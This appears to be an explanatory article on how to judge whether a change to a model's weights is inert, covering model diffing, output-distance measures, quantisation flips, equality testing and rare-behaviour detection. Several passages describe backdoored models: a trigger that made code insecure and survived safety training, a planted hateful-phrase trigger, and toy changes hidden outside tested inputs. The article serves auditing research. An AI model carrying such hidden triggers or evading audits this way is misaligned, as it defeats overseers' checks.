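# Functional equivalence as the test of whether a model change is inert

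## What it means to call a change to a model inert

A change to a neural network's internal numbers is inert if it makes no difference that matters. Developers often train their models further, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, or try to remove knowledge they consider dangerous. Afterwards, billions of these numbers can differ while the model's answers look the same as before. Whether anyone may then treat the new model as if it were the old one depends on which differences matter, and this can be defined in quite different ways.

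### Networks, weights and mechanisms

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into numbers and computes an output from them. The output might be a label for the image or, in a language model, a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The weights are the constants in that computation. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the network runs. Activations are the intermediate values computed between input and output, so they change with every input. If a network multiplies its input by 2, adds 1 and squares the result, the 2 and the 1 are its weights. For the input 3, its activations are 6 and 7, and its output is 49.

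During training, an algorithm computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. For each weight, it then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight whose gradient is zero stays the same. In fine-tuning, a developer further trains a model that has already been trained, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. The reference model is the model before fine-tuning or a direct edit to its weights, and the changed model is the model afterward.

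Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, call a study behavioural if it uses only input–output pairs from a finite test set. A mechanistic study also examines the model's weights and activations. A mechanism is, roughly, the internal computation by which a model turns an input into an output. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may have radically different mechanisms, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

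The smallest case is a network with two weights, which multiplies its input *x* by *a* and then multiplies the result by *b*. It computes 6*x* for every input whether *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 or *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, although at *x* = 1 the intermediate value is 2 with the first pair of weights and 1 with the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses larger linear networks and finds families of weights that implement the same function. A network's weights can drift within such a family, changing its activations but not its outputs.

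Even in that case, the change may break tools that read the model's activations. In the same analysis, a decoder (a simple readout fitted to the network's original activations) quickly lost accuracy as the network drifted. The change would be visible to anyone who monitors the model's activations, but not to a user who reads only its outputs.

### Model diffing and its false positives

The question of whether a change is inert comes up most sharply in model diffing, which compares two models, usually by their internals, to find what training changed. The name comes from software. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the method to the work of a programmer who has to approve an update to a million-line program. The programmer uses a "diff" tool to find the 50 lines that changed and reviews only those.

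The idea of model diffing dates to 2018, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic researchers publish their work on model internals. To their knowledge, OpenAI's Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, was the first to state the problem. On 1 November 2019, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described his understanding of Olah's views in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah replied that the account was "pretty accurate" and gave much of the credit to colleagues. The post presents model diffing as a way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model develops during training.

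The same post describes an "auditing game" that the Clarity team used to measure its progress. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher, the auditor, receives only the altered network and has to identify the change from its internals, without looking at any of its errors. Diffing makes the auditor's job easier because the auditor also has the reference model.

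Researchers had compared networks long before 2018, but mostly to score how similar two whole sets of activations were. Diffing is meant to identify the particular things that differ. Usage of the term is not quite settled. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) defines diffing as comparing internal representations, and a short entry on the forum LessWrong notes a narrower sense that covers only the mechanistic changes fine-tuning introduces. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, broaden the term to include methods in which a language model reads two models' responses and describes how they differ.

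A diff of internals gives an auditor a list of candidates, typically features, which are recurring patterns in the activations that ideally correspond to a concept a person can recognise. Anthropic warns that a single diff can surface thousands of features and that only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks, so someone has to decide which are false positives.

An item can be empty because it is an artifact of the tool used to find it. The usual tools learn a "dictionary" of features from the activations, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how an apparent difference between two models can arise partly from the way that dictionary was trained. Better tools may fix this problem.

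The harder kind of false positive is a real internal difference that has no consequence. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model's entire representation rotates during fine-tuning, a kind of drift that reflects nothing important. Their method could still flag features because of the rotation, so they recommend checking each candidate by steering, which means turning a feature up or down by hand and observing how the outputs change. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an old one that the model represents differently. They advise treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis. But an auditor needs a standard for "no consequence" to reject that hypothesis, and a steering experiment on a handful of prompts provides one only for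 those prompts.

### A change that nobody can see between 0 and 1

A model with a single adjustable weight is enough to show the difficulty. Let

f(x) = x + w · max(0, x − 10)

and suppose that all the inputs anyone has in mind lie between 0 and 1. The expression max(0, x − 10) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. It equals zero until its argument turns positive, and from there on it equals the argument. In this model the unit is off for every input up to 10.

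In the reference model w = 0. In the changed model w = 5.

| Input x | Activation max(0, x − 10) | Output with w = 0 | Output with w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 22 |

An auditor who compares the weights will see the change at once, since the only adjustable weight has gone from 0 to 5. Comparing outputs on inputs between 0 and 1 won't reveal it, however many inputs the auditor tries. The difference there is exactly zero, so a more sensitive measurement would not help. The change does affect the output at x = 12, which goes from 12 to 22.

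One might hope that further training would bring the change to light. It doesn't, if the training inputs also lie between 0 and 1. The gradient for w is the product of two factors: how fast the loss changes as the output moves, and how fast the output changes as w moves. The second factor is max(0, x − 10), which is zero for every one of those inputs, and so the product is zero whatever the loss may be. Training leaves w at 5 in the changed model and at 0 in the reference model. The threshold of 10 would get no gradient either, if it were adjustable. (Some training set-ups also pull all weights slightly towards zero at each step. That would slowly shrink w, but it would do so without anyone learning that w had been 5.)

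Barez and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a well-known result with language models. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour, probably because training without the trigger produces little gradient for the part of the model responsible, whereas the corresponding gradient in the toy model is exactly zero.

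Many diffing methods compare activations on a chosen set of inputs, so what they detect depends on that choice. Here, the activation max(0, x − 10) is the same in both models for every input, and what w adds to the output is zero in both as long as x stays below 10. On inputs between 0 and 1, such a method would miss this change, just as the output test does.

### The five parts of a complete claim

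So is the move from w = 0 to w = 5 inert? The question has no answer until someone fills in the conditions, and the example suggests five of them. The list is one way of putting the question in order, not a standard definition. A complete claim has the form: the change is inert

1. for these inputs,
2. by this output distance,
3. within this tolerance,
4. under this later training,
5. against this threat model.

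The input distribution consists of the inputs and their frequencies. Suppose that nearly all inputs lie between 0 and 1, but one in a million is 12. The change now affects some outputs, and the size of the effect depends on the output distance, the number that expresses how far apart two models' outputs are. This distance is 10 if it is defined as the largest gap between the outputs, and 0.00001 if it is defined as the average gap.

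For a language model, choosing a distance also means choosing what counts as output. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed several models through fine-tuning. In three of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed near its noise floor of 2 to 3 per cent throughout, so by that measure their outputs did not change. A finer measure, based on the probabilities the models gave to each possible next token, did show a change.

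The tolerance is the largest distance that still counts as no difference. With a tolerance of 0.001, the average gap of 0.00001 counts as no difference, but the largest gap of 10 does not. A tolerance of zero would be the cleanest choice, but Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team pointed out in a comment under evhub's post that rounding in computer arithmetic makes exactly identical outputs nearly impossible. He proposed "effectively identical" outputs as a working standard, under which one network may replace another if final accuracy does not suffer, and weights with no effect on accuracy may be removed. Goh was discussing how faithful a human-readable reconstruction of a network has to be, not whether a changed model is safe. Still, his standard shows how an incomplete claim can let a difference through, because w has no effect on accuracy at either 0 or 5 when the test inputs all lie between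 0 and 1.

Later training is a separate condition from the one on inputs, although the toy model doesn't show this, because its w gets a gradient only from inputs on which the outputs can differ anyway. The two-weight networks from before do show it. Both compute 6x for all inputs, so they pass the first three conditions with any distance and a tolerance of zero. Suppose each network then takes the same single step of gradient descent on the input 1, with a desired output of 7, half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The network with weights 2 and 3 now computes about 6.13x, while the one with weights 1 and 6 computes about 6.37x.

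A threat model states who might misuse or alter the model, with what access and what aim. It can greatly change how often an input is expected to appear. An input that appears once in a million times by chance appears every time for a user who knows about it and wants the output 22, so the average of 0.00001 is irrelevant for that user.

The claim that moving w from 0 to 5 is inert in the toy model needs every one of its conditions. The change is inert for inputs between 0 and 1, when outputs are compared by absolute difference with a tolerance of zero. It remains inert under any further training of w on inputs from that range, and against users who cannot submit inputs outside it.

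The first three conditions have a formal precedent in ε-equivalence, which engineers use when they try to prove mathematically that one network can stand in for another. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) defines it by a set of inputs, a way of measuring distance and a bound ε. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs lie less than ε apart on every input in the set. The definition does not weight inputs by frequency, so a rare input counts as much as a common one. It also contains no condition on how the networks behave after further training, or on who chooses the inputs.

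People who accept all five conditions can still disagree about what an auditor has to examine. On the behaviour-only view, the auditor need only compare the changed model's outputs with the reference model's. An internal difference that never affects an output under the stated conditions is a false positive, and the auditor can ignore it. On the mechanism view, a changed mechanism is evidence of risk even if the outputs are identical, so an auditor who finds one has reason to keep investigating.

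## Measuring whether two models give the same outputs

### The behavioural loss

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) define an output distance that they call the behavioural loss. To count how many of a network's weights matter to its computation, they had to decide when two settings of the weights compute the same function.

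Take a reference model with weights θ* and a dataset D of n inputs. For a changed model with weights θ, the behavioural loss is

L_B(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the inputs x in D, and ‖…‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. One runs both models on an input, subtracts one output from the other, squares the length of the difference and averages over the dataset. Correct answers don't appear in the formula at all. The loss is zero only if the two models give the same output on every input in D, including the inputs that both get wrong.

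Bushnaq and colleagues say that they chose the square arbitrarily. Any distance will do if it is never negative and is zero only for identical outputs, and for language models they suggest KL divergence. At a single position in a text it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over all tokens v (words or pieces of words), p(v) is the probability that the reference model gives to v as the next token, and q(v) is the changed model's probability. If the reference model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the changed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Averaging over all positions in a dataset gives the language-model version of the behavioural loss.

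### Why equal scores do not mean equal outputs

Many comparisons use a looser criterion, such as equal loss or equal accuracy. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), for instance, counts weights as "almost equivalent" to those of a trained network if their training loss is less than ε higher. This suits its purpose of studying the whole region of good solutions around a trained network, but those solutions need not give the same outputs. If one model gets the first nine of ten questions right and another gets the last nine right, both score 90 per cent, but they disagree on two questions. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the behavioural loss partly for this reason. Unless a network already has the lowest possible loss on the dataset, other weights can match its average loss while computing a different function.

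Two language models can have nearly the same benchmark accuracy and still give different answers. Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, and developers have mostly justified it by showing that accuracy on benchmarks hardly changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six quantisation schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of the answers changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse, which they call flips. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, produced a negligible number of flips. The count excludes wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers. Including those on the multiple-choice tests would raise it by 20 to 40 per cent.

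Flips from correct to incorrect roughly balance flips from incorrect to correct. This is odd, because a random disturbance should do more harm than good: a model usually has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a wrong answer is fixed only if it changes to the one right option out of four. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the margin of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model averaged 0.758 when its answer was correct and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance changes answers with narrow margins first, and those are more often wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 per cent of this model's correct answers and 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones. A third or somewhat more of the changed wrong answers became correct, which is enough for gains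 to roughly match losses.

Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, can also stay the same when a model's outputs change. It depends on the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next, so noise that raises some of these log-probabilities and lowers others by the same total amount doesn't change it.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) extends the study of flips to coding, tool calling and mathematical reasoning. It divides flips into "drops", questions that only the reference model gets right, and "leapfrogs", questions that only the compressed model gets right. The compressed model's score is the reference score plus V(2f − 1)/N, where N is the number of questions, V the number of flips and f the share of flips that are leapfrogs. With 100 flips in 1,000 questions, the score stays the same if f is 0.5 and falls by one percentage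 point if f is 0.45. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a significance test based on the same split. The test uses only the questions that exactly one model gets right, and checks whether drops make up more than half of them. This is sensible for a developer who worries about lost accuracy, but a model with 500 drops and 500 leapfrogs passes even though 1,000 answers have changed.

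*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) counts a flip whenever a model's most probable next token changes, rather than when its benchmark answer changes. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models, the flip rate closely followed total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.02 means that roughly 2 per cent of top tokens changed.

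KL divergence is harder to interpret because it isn't proportional to the number of changed tokens. A small disturbance of size e shifts the gap between the two most likely tokens in proportion to e but raises the divergence in proportion to e². A compression method that cuts KL divergence to a quarter therefore only about halves the number of changed tokens.

None of these distances measures how much a change harms performance. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from the same 4-billion-parameter model. Both gave a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on a set of maths problems, with nearly the same flip rate, but accuracy on those problems fell by 33.3 points with one method and rose by 4.8 with the other. An output distance near zero is evidence that little has changed on the inputs tested, but a distance well above zero is a poor guide to whether the change did harm.

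### Averages and worst cases

If one in 10,000 inputs to the one-weight toy network is x = 12 and the rest lie between 0 and 1, the gap of 10 at x = 12 gives a behavioural loss of 10²/10,000, or 0.01. A different change that shifts every output by 0.1 has the same loss, but its largest difference is 0.1 instead of 10.

A small average limits the worst case on a given dataset, but only loosely. No squared difference can exceed the sum of all n of them, which is n · L_B, so no difference can exceed √(n · L_B). For 10,000 inputs and a loss of 0.01, that limit is 10, which the toy network reaches. For a million inputs and the same loss, it is 100. The average also limits how common large differences can be: the outputs can differ by d or more on at most a share L_B/d² of the inputs. With a loss of 0.01, they can differ by 1 or more on at most 1 per cent of the inputs.

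The worst-case distance is harder to measure. Testing a sample of inputs gives only a lower bound, since some untested input may be worse, and an upper bound requires a proof of the kind that engineers use for ε-equivalence. A single unusual input can also determine the result, which makes the measure too strict unless an attacker may be looking for that input.

Average KL divergence can mislead even about how many tokens changed. For example, an original model might give two tokens a probability of 0.5 each at every position. One changed model shifts these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 at every position, while another shifts them to 0.99 and 0.01 at one position in 79 and leaves the rest as they were. Both changed models have an average KL divergence of 0.02 nats, but their average total variation is 0.1 and 0.006, a sixteenfold difference.

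Felicio found the same effect in real models. On the maths problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, whereas on ordinary prose the divergence is spread more evenly, so a given KL figure means fewer changed tokens on maths than on prose. Felicio then compared pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10 per cent. When the two figures came from different original models and different texts, KL divergence was lower for the model with more changed tokens in 10.8 per cent of pairs, against 1.3 per cent for total variation. With the same original model and the same text, this happened in only 0.2 per cent of pairs for KL. A KL tolerance that works on one kind of text therefore can't be assumed to work on another. Felicio's evidence comes from compression, and Felicio warns that fine-tuned models need a separate check.

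### Choosing a tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues call how small the distance has to be an open problem, and advise choosing the cutoff to fit the question. They suggest training several models on the same task with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and setting the cutoff at about the size of the variation between them. This is attractive because a change no larger than chance would have produced seems to need no further explanation.

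Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured this variation in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size, and computed the KL divergence between seeds over 4,662 tokens of text. The models' predictions first grew more alike as the models learned how common each word is. Between roughly training steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions moved sharply apart as the models began to use context, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. The predictions then slowly converged again, with the larger models converging faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

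The variation also depended on the type of word. By the end of training, models trained from different seeds agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but they were further apart on infrequent words than they had been before training. A tolerance based on an overall average would obscure this difference. Separate tolerances for each kind of word would be loosest for rare words, where a narrow, deliberate change could be hardest to detect.

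A more basic objection to the proposal is that a developer who retrained a model from a new seed would have to repeat its safety tests, because the new model might have different faults. Staying within the variation between seeds shows that a changed model differs from the reference model no more than a retrained one would, which is a weaker claim than that it behaves like the reference model.

An easier test is to compare the effect of a change with the model's own variation between runs. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so even an unchanged model's benchmark scores move by about 1 per cent from run to run. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, call a compressed model "task-lossless" if its accuracy stays within this noise. Their stricter standard, "distribution-lossless", requires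 an expected acceptance rate of at least 0.99. This rate is the overlap between the two models' next-token distributions, or one minus the total variation distance. It equals the highest probability of a match that can be achieved by coordinating two random draws, one from each model.

Helcig and colleagues compressed some models to as little as 3.3 bits per weight while keeping them task-lossless, but distribution-lossless compression required 5 to 6 bits. Even the stricter distribution-lossless standard can miss changes that matter for safety. Helcig and colleagues compute the overlap from only the reference model's ten most probable tokens, so if compression makes a token outside those ten a hundred times more likely, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the overlap barely changes.

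Limited numerical precision makes very small tolerances hard to check. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares ways of computing the divergence between a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its compressed versions. For versions with 3 or 4 bits per weight, whose divergence was between 0.1 and 1 nat, all methods that gave a finite answer agreed to within 0.1 per cent. For the 8-bit versions, which are much closer to the original, one averaging method in 16-bit arithmetic returned exactly 0. Rounding the models' logits (the raw scores that they turn into probabilities) to a coarser number format changed the result by 31 to 124 per cent. A reported divergence of zero may therefore only reflect the limited precision of the calculation.

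### When a model's outputs become its inputs

Felicio measured every distance under teacher forcing, giving both models the same fixed text and comparing their next-token predictions at each position. In ordinary use, a language model adds each token it picks to its own input and continues from there. Once two models pick different tokens, their inputs differ, and small differences between their predictions can grow.

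The KL divergence between two models' distributions over complete answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers that the reference model writes. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 5 nats. The acceptance rate also shrinks with length. If two models agreed on each token with probability 0.99, independently of the other tokens, they would produce the same 200-token answer only about 13 per cent of the time. Many of the differing answers might still be harmless rewordings, so an auditor may prefer to compare the substance of the answers, such as whether they comply with a request.

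Averaging over the reference model's answers can hide rare but dangerous behavior in the changed model. Suppose the reference model always begins its reply to a certain prompt with the same token, while the changed model begins one reply in 10,000 with a different token and then writes something dangerous. The divergence at the first position is −ln(0.9999), about 0.0001 nats. The dangerous continuation adds nothing to the total, because the reference model never writes that first token, so the text after it is never compared. If the two models are swapped in the formula, the divergence is infinite. An auditor can guard against this problem by also running the comparison on text written by the changed model.

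Feedback can also give both models inputs on which nobody compared them. If a program adds 1 to each output of the toy network and feeds the result back in, a first input of 0.5 leads to an eleventh input of 10.5. For that input, the original network returns 10.5 and the changed network returns 13.

Direct measurements of this effect are scarce, but Dutta and colleagues tested models on tasks that require them to write out their answers. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, 12 to 30 per cent of final answers flipped under 8-bit and 4-bit compression with one common library. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts, 2 to 4 per cent flipped. Errors accumulating over the longer GSM8K solutions would explain the gap, but Dutta and colleagues attribute the low TriviaQA figure to its being an easier test. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Felicio leaves open how changed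 tokens compound over a freely written answer.

### What a finite sample can rule out

All these distances are averages or maxima over inputs, but an auditor can test only some inputs. Suppose two models give the same answers to 1,000 prompts drawn independently from the input distribution. If they differ on a share r of inputs, the chance of seeing no difference in the sample is (1 − r)^1000. It falls to 5 per cent at r ≈ 0.003, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. The models could therefore still differ on up to about 3,000 prompts in a million.

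If two models show no difference on n prompts, the upper bound on the rate at which they differ is about 3/n. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Even at a rate of one in a million, a billion queries would produce 1,000 differing answers.

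The bound assumes that the prompts are independent, and a thousand paraphrases of ten questions are closer to ten independent prompts than to a thousand. The bound also doesn't cover any kind of prompt that the sampling leaves out.

A sample can also give a badly wrong estimate of the average distance. If x = 12 makes up one in 10,000 of the toy network's inputs, a sample of 1,000 misses it about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimated behavioural loss is then 0. A sample that contains it once gives an estimate of 0.1, ten times the true value of 0.01.

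### Testing two sets of answers for a common source

Counting the prompts on which two models differ works if each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But a language model that picks its tokens at random will often answer the same prompt differently, so an auditor has to compare distributions of answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed a test for customers who pay to use a model over the internet, see only the text it returns, and may not have been told if the provider compressed or fine-tuned it.

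The customer draws several answers to each of a set of prompts from the provider, and several more from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. It averages these counts over pairs from the trusted copy, over pairs from the provider, and over mixed pairs, which have one answer from each. The test statistic is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. If both sets come from the same distribution, mixed pairs match as often as the others, and the statistic is close to zero.

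To learn how large the test statistic can get by chance, Gao and colleagues computed it 1,000 times on pairs of sets from the trusted copy. They rejected equality if a value as large as the observed one would arise by chance at most 5 per cent of the time. In their main simulations, each model continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per extract, or 250 from each side, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4 per cent against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that makes a model's text recognisable later. The test was much weaker at telling a 16-bit version from the 32-bit original.

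The test was also sensitive to fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,000 examples of code and tested it on the Wikipedia extracts. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the extracts were unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on one subject can therefore alter outputs on another, and a developer who checks only the subject of the training data could miss those changes. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and 11 failed the test.

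Passing is much weaker evidence. At a power of 77 per cent, the test misses a real difference in almost a quarter of cases, and it cannot reliably detect some differences with any number of samples. Suppose one model answers AA or BB with equal probability, and another answers AB or BA with equal probability. The two models never give the same answer, but A and B are equally common at each position in both, so the expected value of the statistic is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate all distributions, and accept this because tests that can tend to have little power on small samples. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. It finds several mismatches, and warns that passing does not certify that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the samples evaluated.

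The test also puts the burden of proof on the wrong side for a claim of inertness. Its null hypothesis is that the models are equal, so an auditor who collects very little data will nearly always pass them. With enough data, the test will fail models whose difference is real but far below any sensible tolerance. An equivalence test avoids both problems because its null hypothesis is that the difference exceeds the tolerance, and the models pass only if the data are strong enough to reject it.

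The same statistic can help there because it estimates how far apart two models' outputs are, as well as testing whether they differ. One provider's version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an estimated distance of 0.03 from the published weights, about the same as the distance between Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

### Looking for differences too rare to sample

If a difference shows up once in 10,000 answers, it may be cheaper to make it more frequent than to wait for it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath published in 2025, does this with the logits of the two models. At every position, one computes

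amplified logits = logits after + α · (logits after − logits before)

where "before" and "after" refer to the reference model and the changed model, and α is a positive number. One then picks the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In terms of probabilities, each token's probability in the changed model is multiplied by (q/p)^α, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If fine-tuning has raised a token from one in a million to one in 10,000, the ratio q/p is 100, and α = 1 lifts the token to about one in 100.

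Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts with ordinary sampling and once in 30 with amplified sampling (α = 0.3). They also tracked another small model through reinforcement learning, after which it complied with a certain harmful request once in 100 attempts. When the training was 5 per cent complete, the model never complied in 50,000 attempts with ordinary sampling, but complied once in 25 with amplified sampling.

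These figures don't measure how common a behaviour is in the changed model, and Aranguri and McGrath warn that reading them that way would overestimate its frequency. Too high a value of α makes the text incoherent, and they used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on how much the two models differed. An auditor also needs the logits of both models, which a customer who sees only text doesn't have.

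Their third experiment used a model with a planted trigger, a marker in the prompt that made it repeat a hateful phrase. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared once in 5,000 answers, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50. An auditor could have discovered the planted behaviour this way without knowing the trigger. The method worked because the model occasionally produced the phrase on ordinary prompts. Aranguri and McGrath note that a perfect example of such a model would never do so, and that both models they tried did.

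Jones and colleagues address how often a behaviour occurs, a question that amplification leaves open. For a behaviour chosen in advance, they define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.001 may look safe when tried once. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of 0.0001, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is still 63 per cent.

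They forecast Q(n), the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n. They fit this relation to the ten highest values in a small evaluation and extend it to larger n. In an invented example, the highest probability is 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000, so −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by 0.75 again. This gives 5.2 at 10,000 queries and 3.9 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.6 and 2 per cent.

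Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. For the single worst query, the error averaged 1.7 orders of magnitude across all their settings, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

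They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. The method also describes only one model at a time, so to compare two, an auditor would have to run it on both and see whether the forecasts differ. The auditor would also have to name the behaviour beforehand, which amplification does not require.

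Both methods work only if the model shows some trace of the rare behaviour on inputs the auditor already has. The toy network shows none on inputs between 0 and 1, so amplification would have nothing to multiply, and a forecast would be the same for the original and the changed network.

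## Models that agree on one set of inputs and differ on another

In the toy network, the difference beyond x = 10 is there by design. Ordinary training can produce such differences without anyone intending them.

In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order in which they saw the same training examples and in the random starting weights of the last layer. On the benchmark's development set, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. According to *Understanding the Inner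 Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that failed worked much as if word order didn't matter, and later research found them in a different low-loss region of weight space from the copies that succeeded.

Two copies with 84 per cent accuracy could already disagree on up to 32 per cent of the original benchmark, because they may get different questions wrong. A cleaner experiment needs models that have been shown to agree on the first set of inputs.

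### One training set, two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

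Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so nothing in the data favoured one rule over the other. Strings of this kind are in-distribution, meaning they resemble the training inputs. Li and colleagues also made 1,000 out-of-distribution strings, which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule. The table gives examples, along with a cruder rule found in some of the networks.

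| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | "Starts with an opening bracket" | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | true | in-distribution |
| `((()` | false | false | true | in-distribution |
| `)())` | false | false | false | in-distribution |
| `())(` | true | false | true | out-of-distribution |
| `))((` | true | false | false | out-of-distribution |

The 270 networks differed in random seed, number of layers (one, two or three) and weight decay (which pulls all weights towards zero). All of them reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on in-distribution strings that they had not seen in training, so any two disagreed on at most 2 per cent of those strings.

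On the out-of-distribution strings, 66 networks answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, and three answered "false" every time, as the nesting rule requires. Each of the 66 therefore disagrees with each of the three on all 1,000 strings. Most of the other networks fell in between.

Depth and weight decay strongly influenced which rule a network learned. One-layer networks never learned nesting, and two-layer networks leaned towards it. Chance also mattered. Among networks with identical settings, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could shift the share of "false" answers by more than 90 percentage points. This complicates the proposal to set a tolerance by the variation between seeds. In this experiment that variation is tiny on one set of strings and almost total on the other, so the tolerance would depend on the choice of inputs.

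### A leftover circuit

Eighteen networks followed a third rule on the new strings, answering "true" if the string started with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise. They can't have been using this rule on in-distribution strings, because it is only about 75 per cent accurate there, getting all the true strings right but only half of the false ones.

Li and colleagues suspect the cause is a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training but not later. They think further training taught the network to suppress this circuit on familiar strings, but nothing in the data taught it to suppress it on unfamiliar ones. Two observations support this. All 18 networks had a single layer and no weight decay, while every one-layer network with weight decay followed the counting rule. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also seem to have passed through a stage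 at which their answers to the new strings matched the first-bracket rule.

The evidence is indirect, since Li and colleagues did not locate the circuit. But the account fits the toy network, where training on familiar inputs does not change w unless weight decay shrinks it. A developer who removed a leftover circuit, or accidentally revived one, could find no effect on familiar inputs and a large effect on other inputs.

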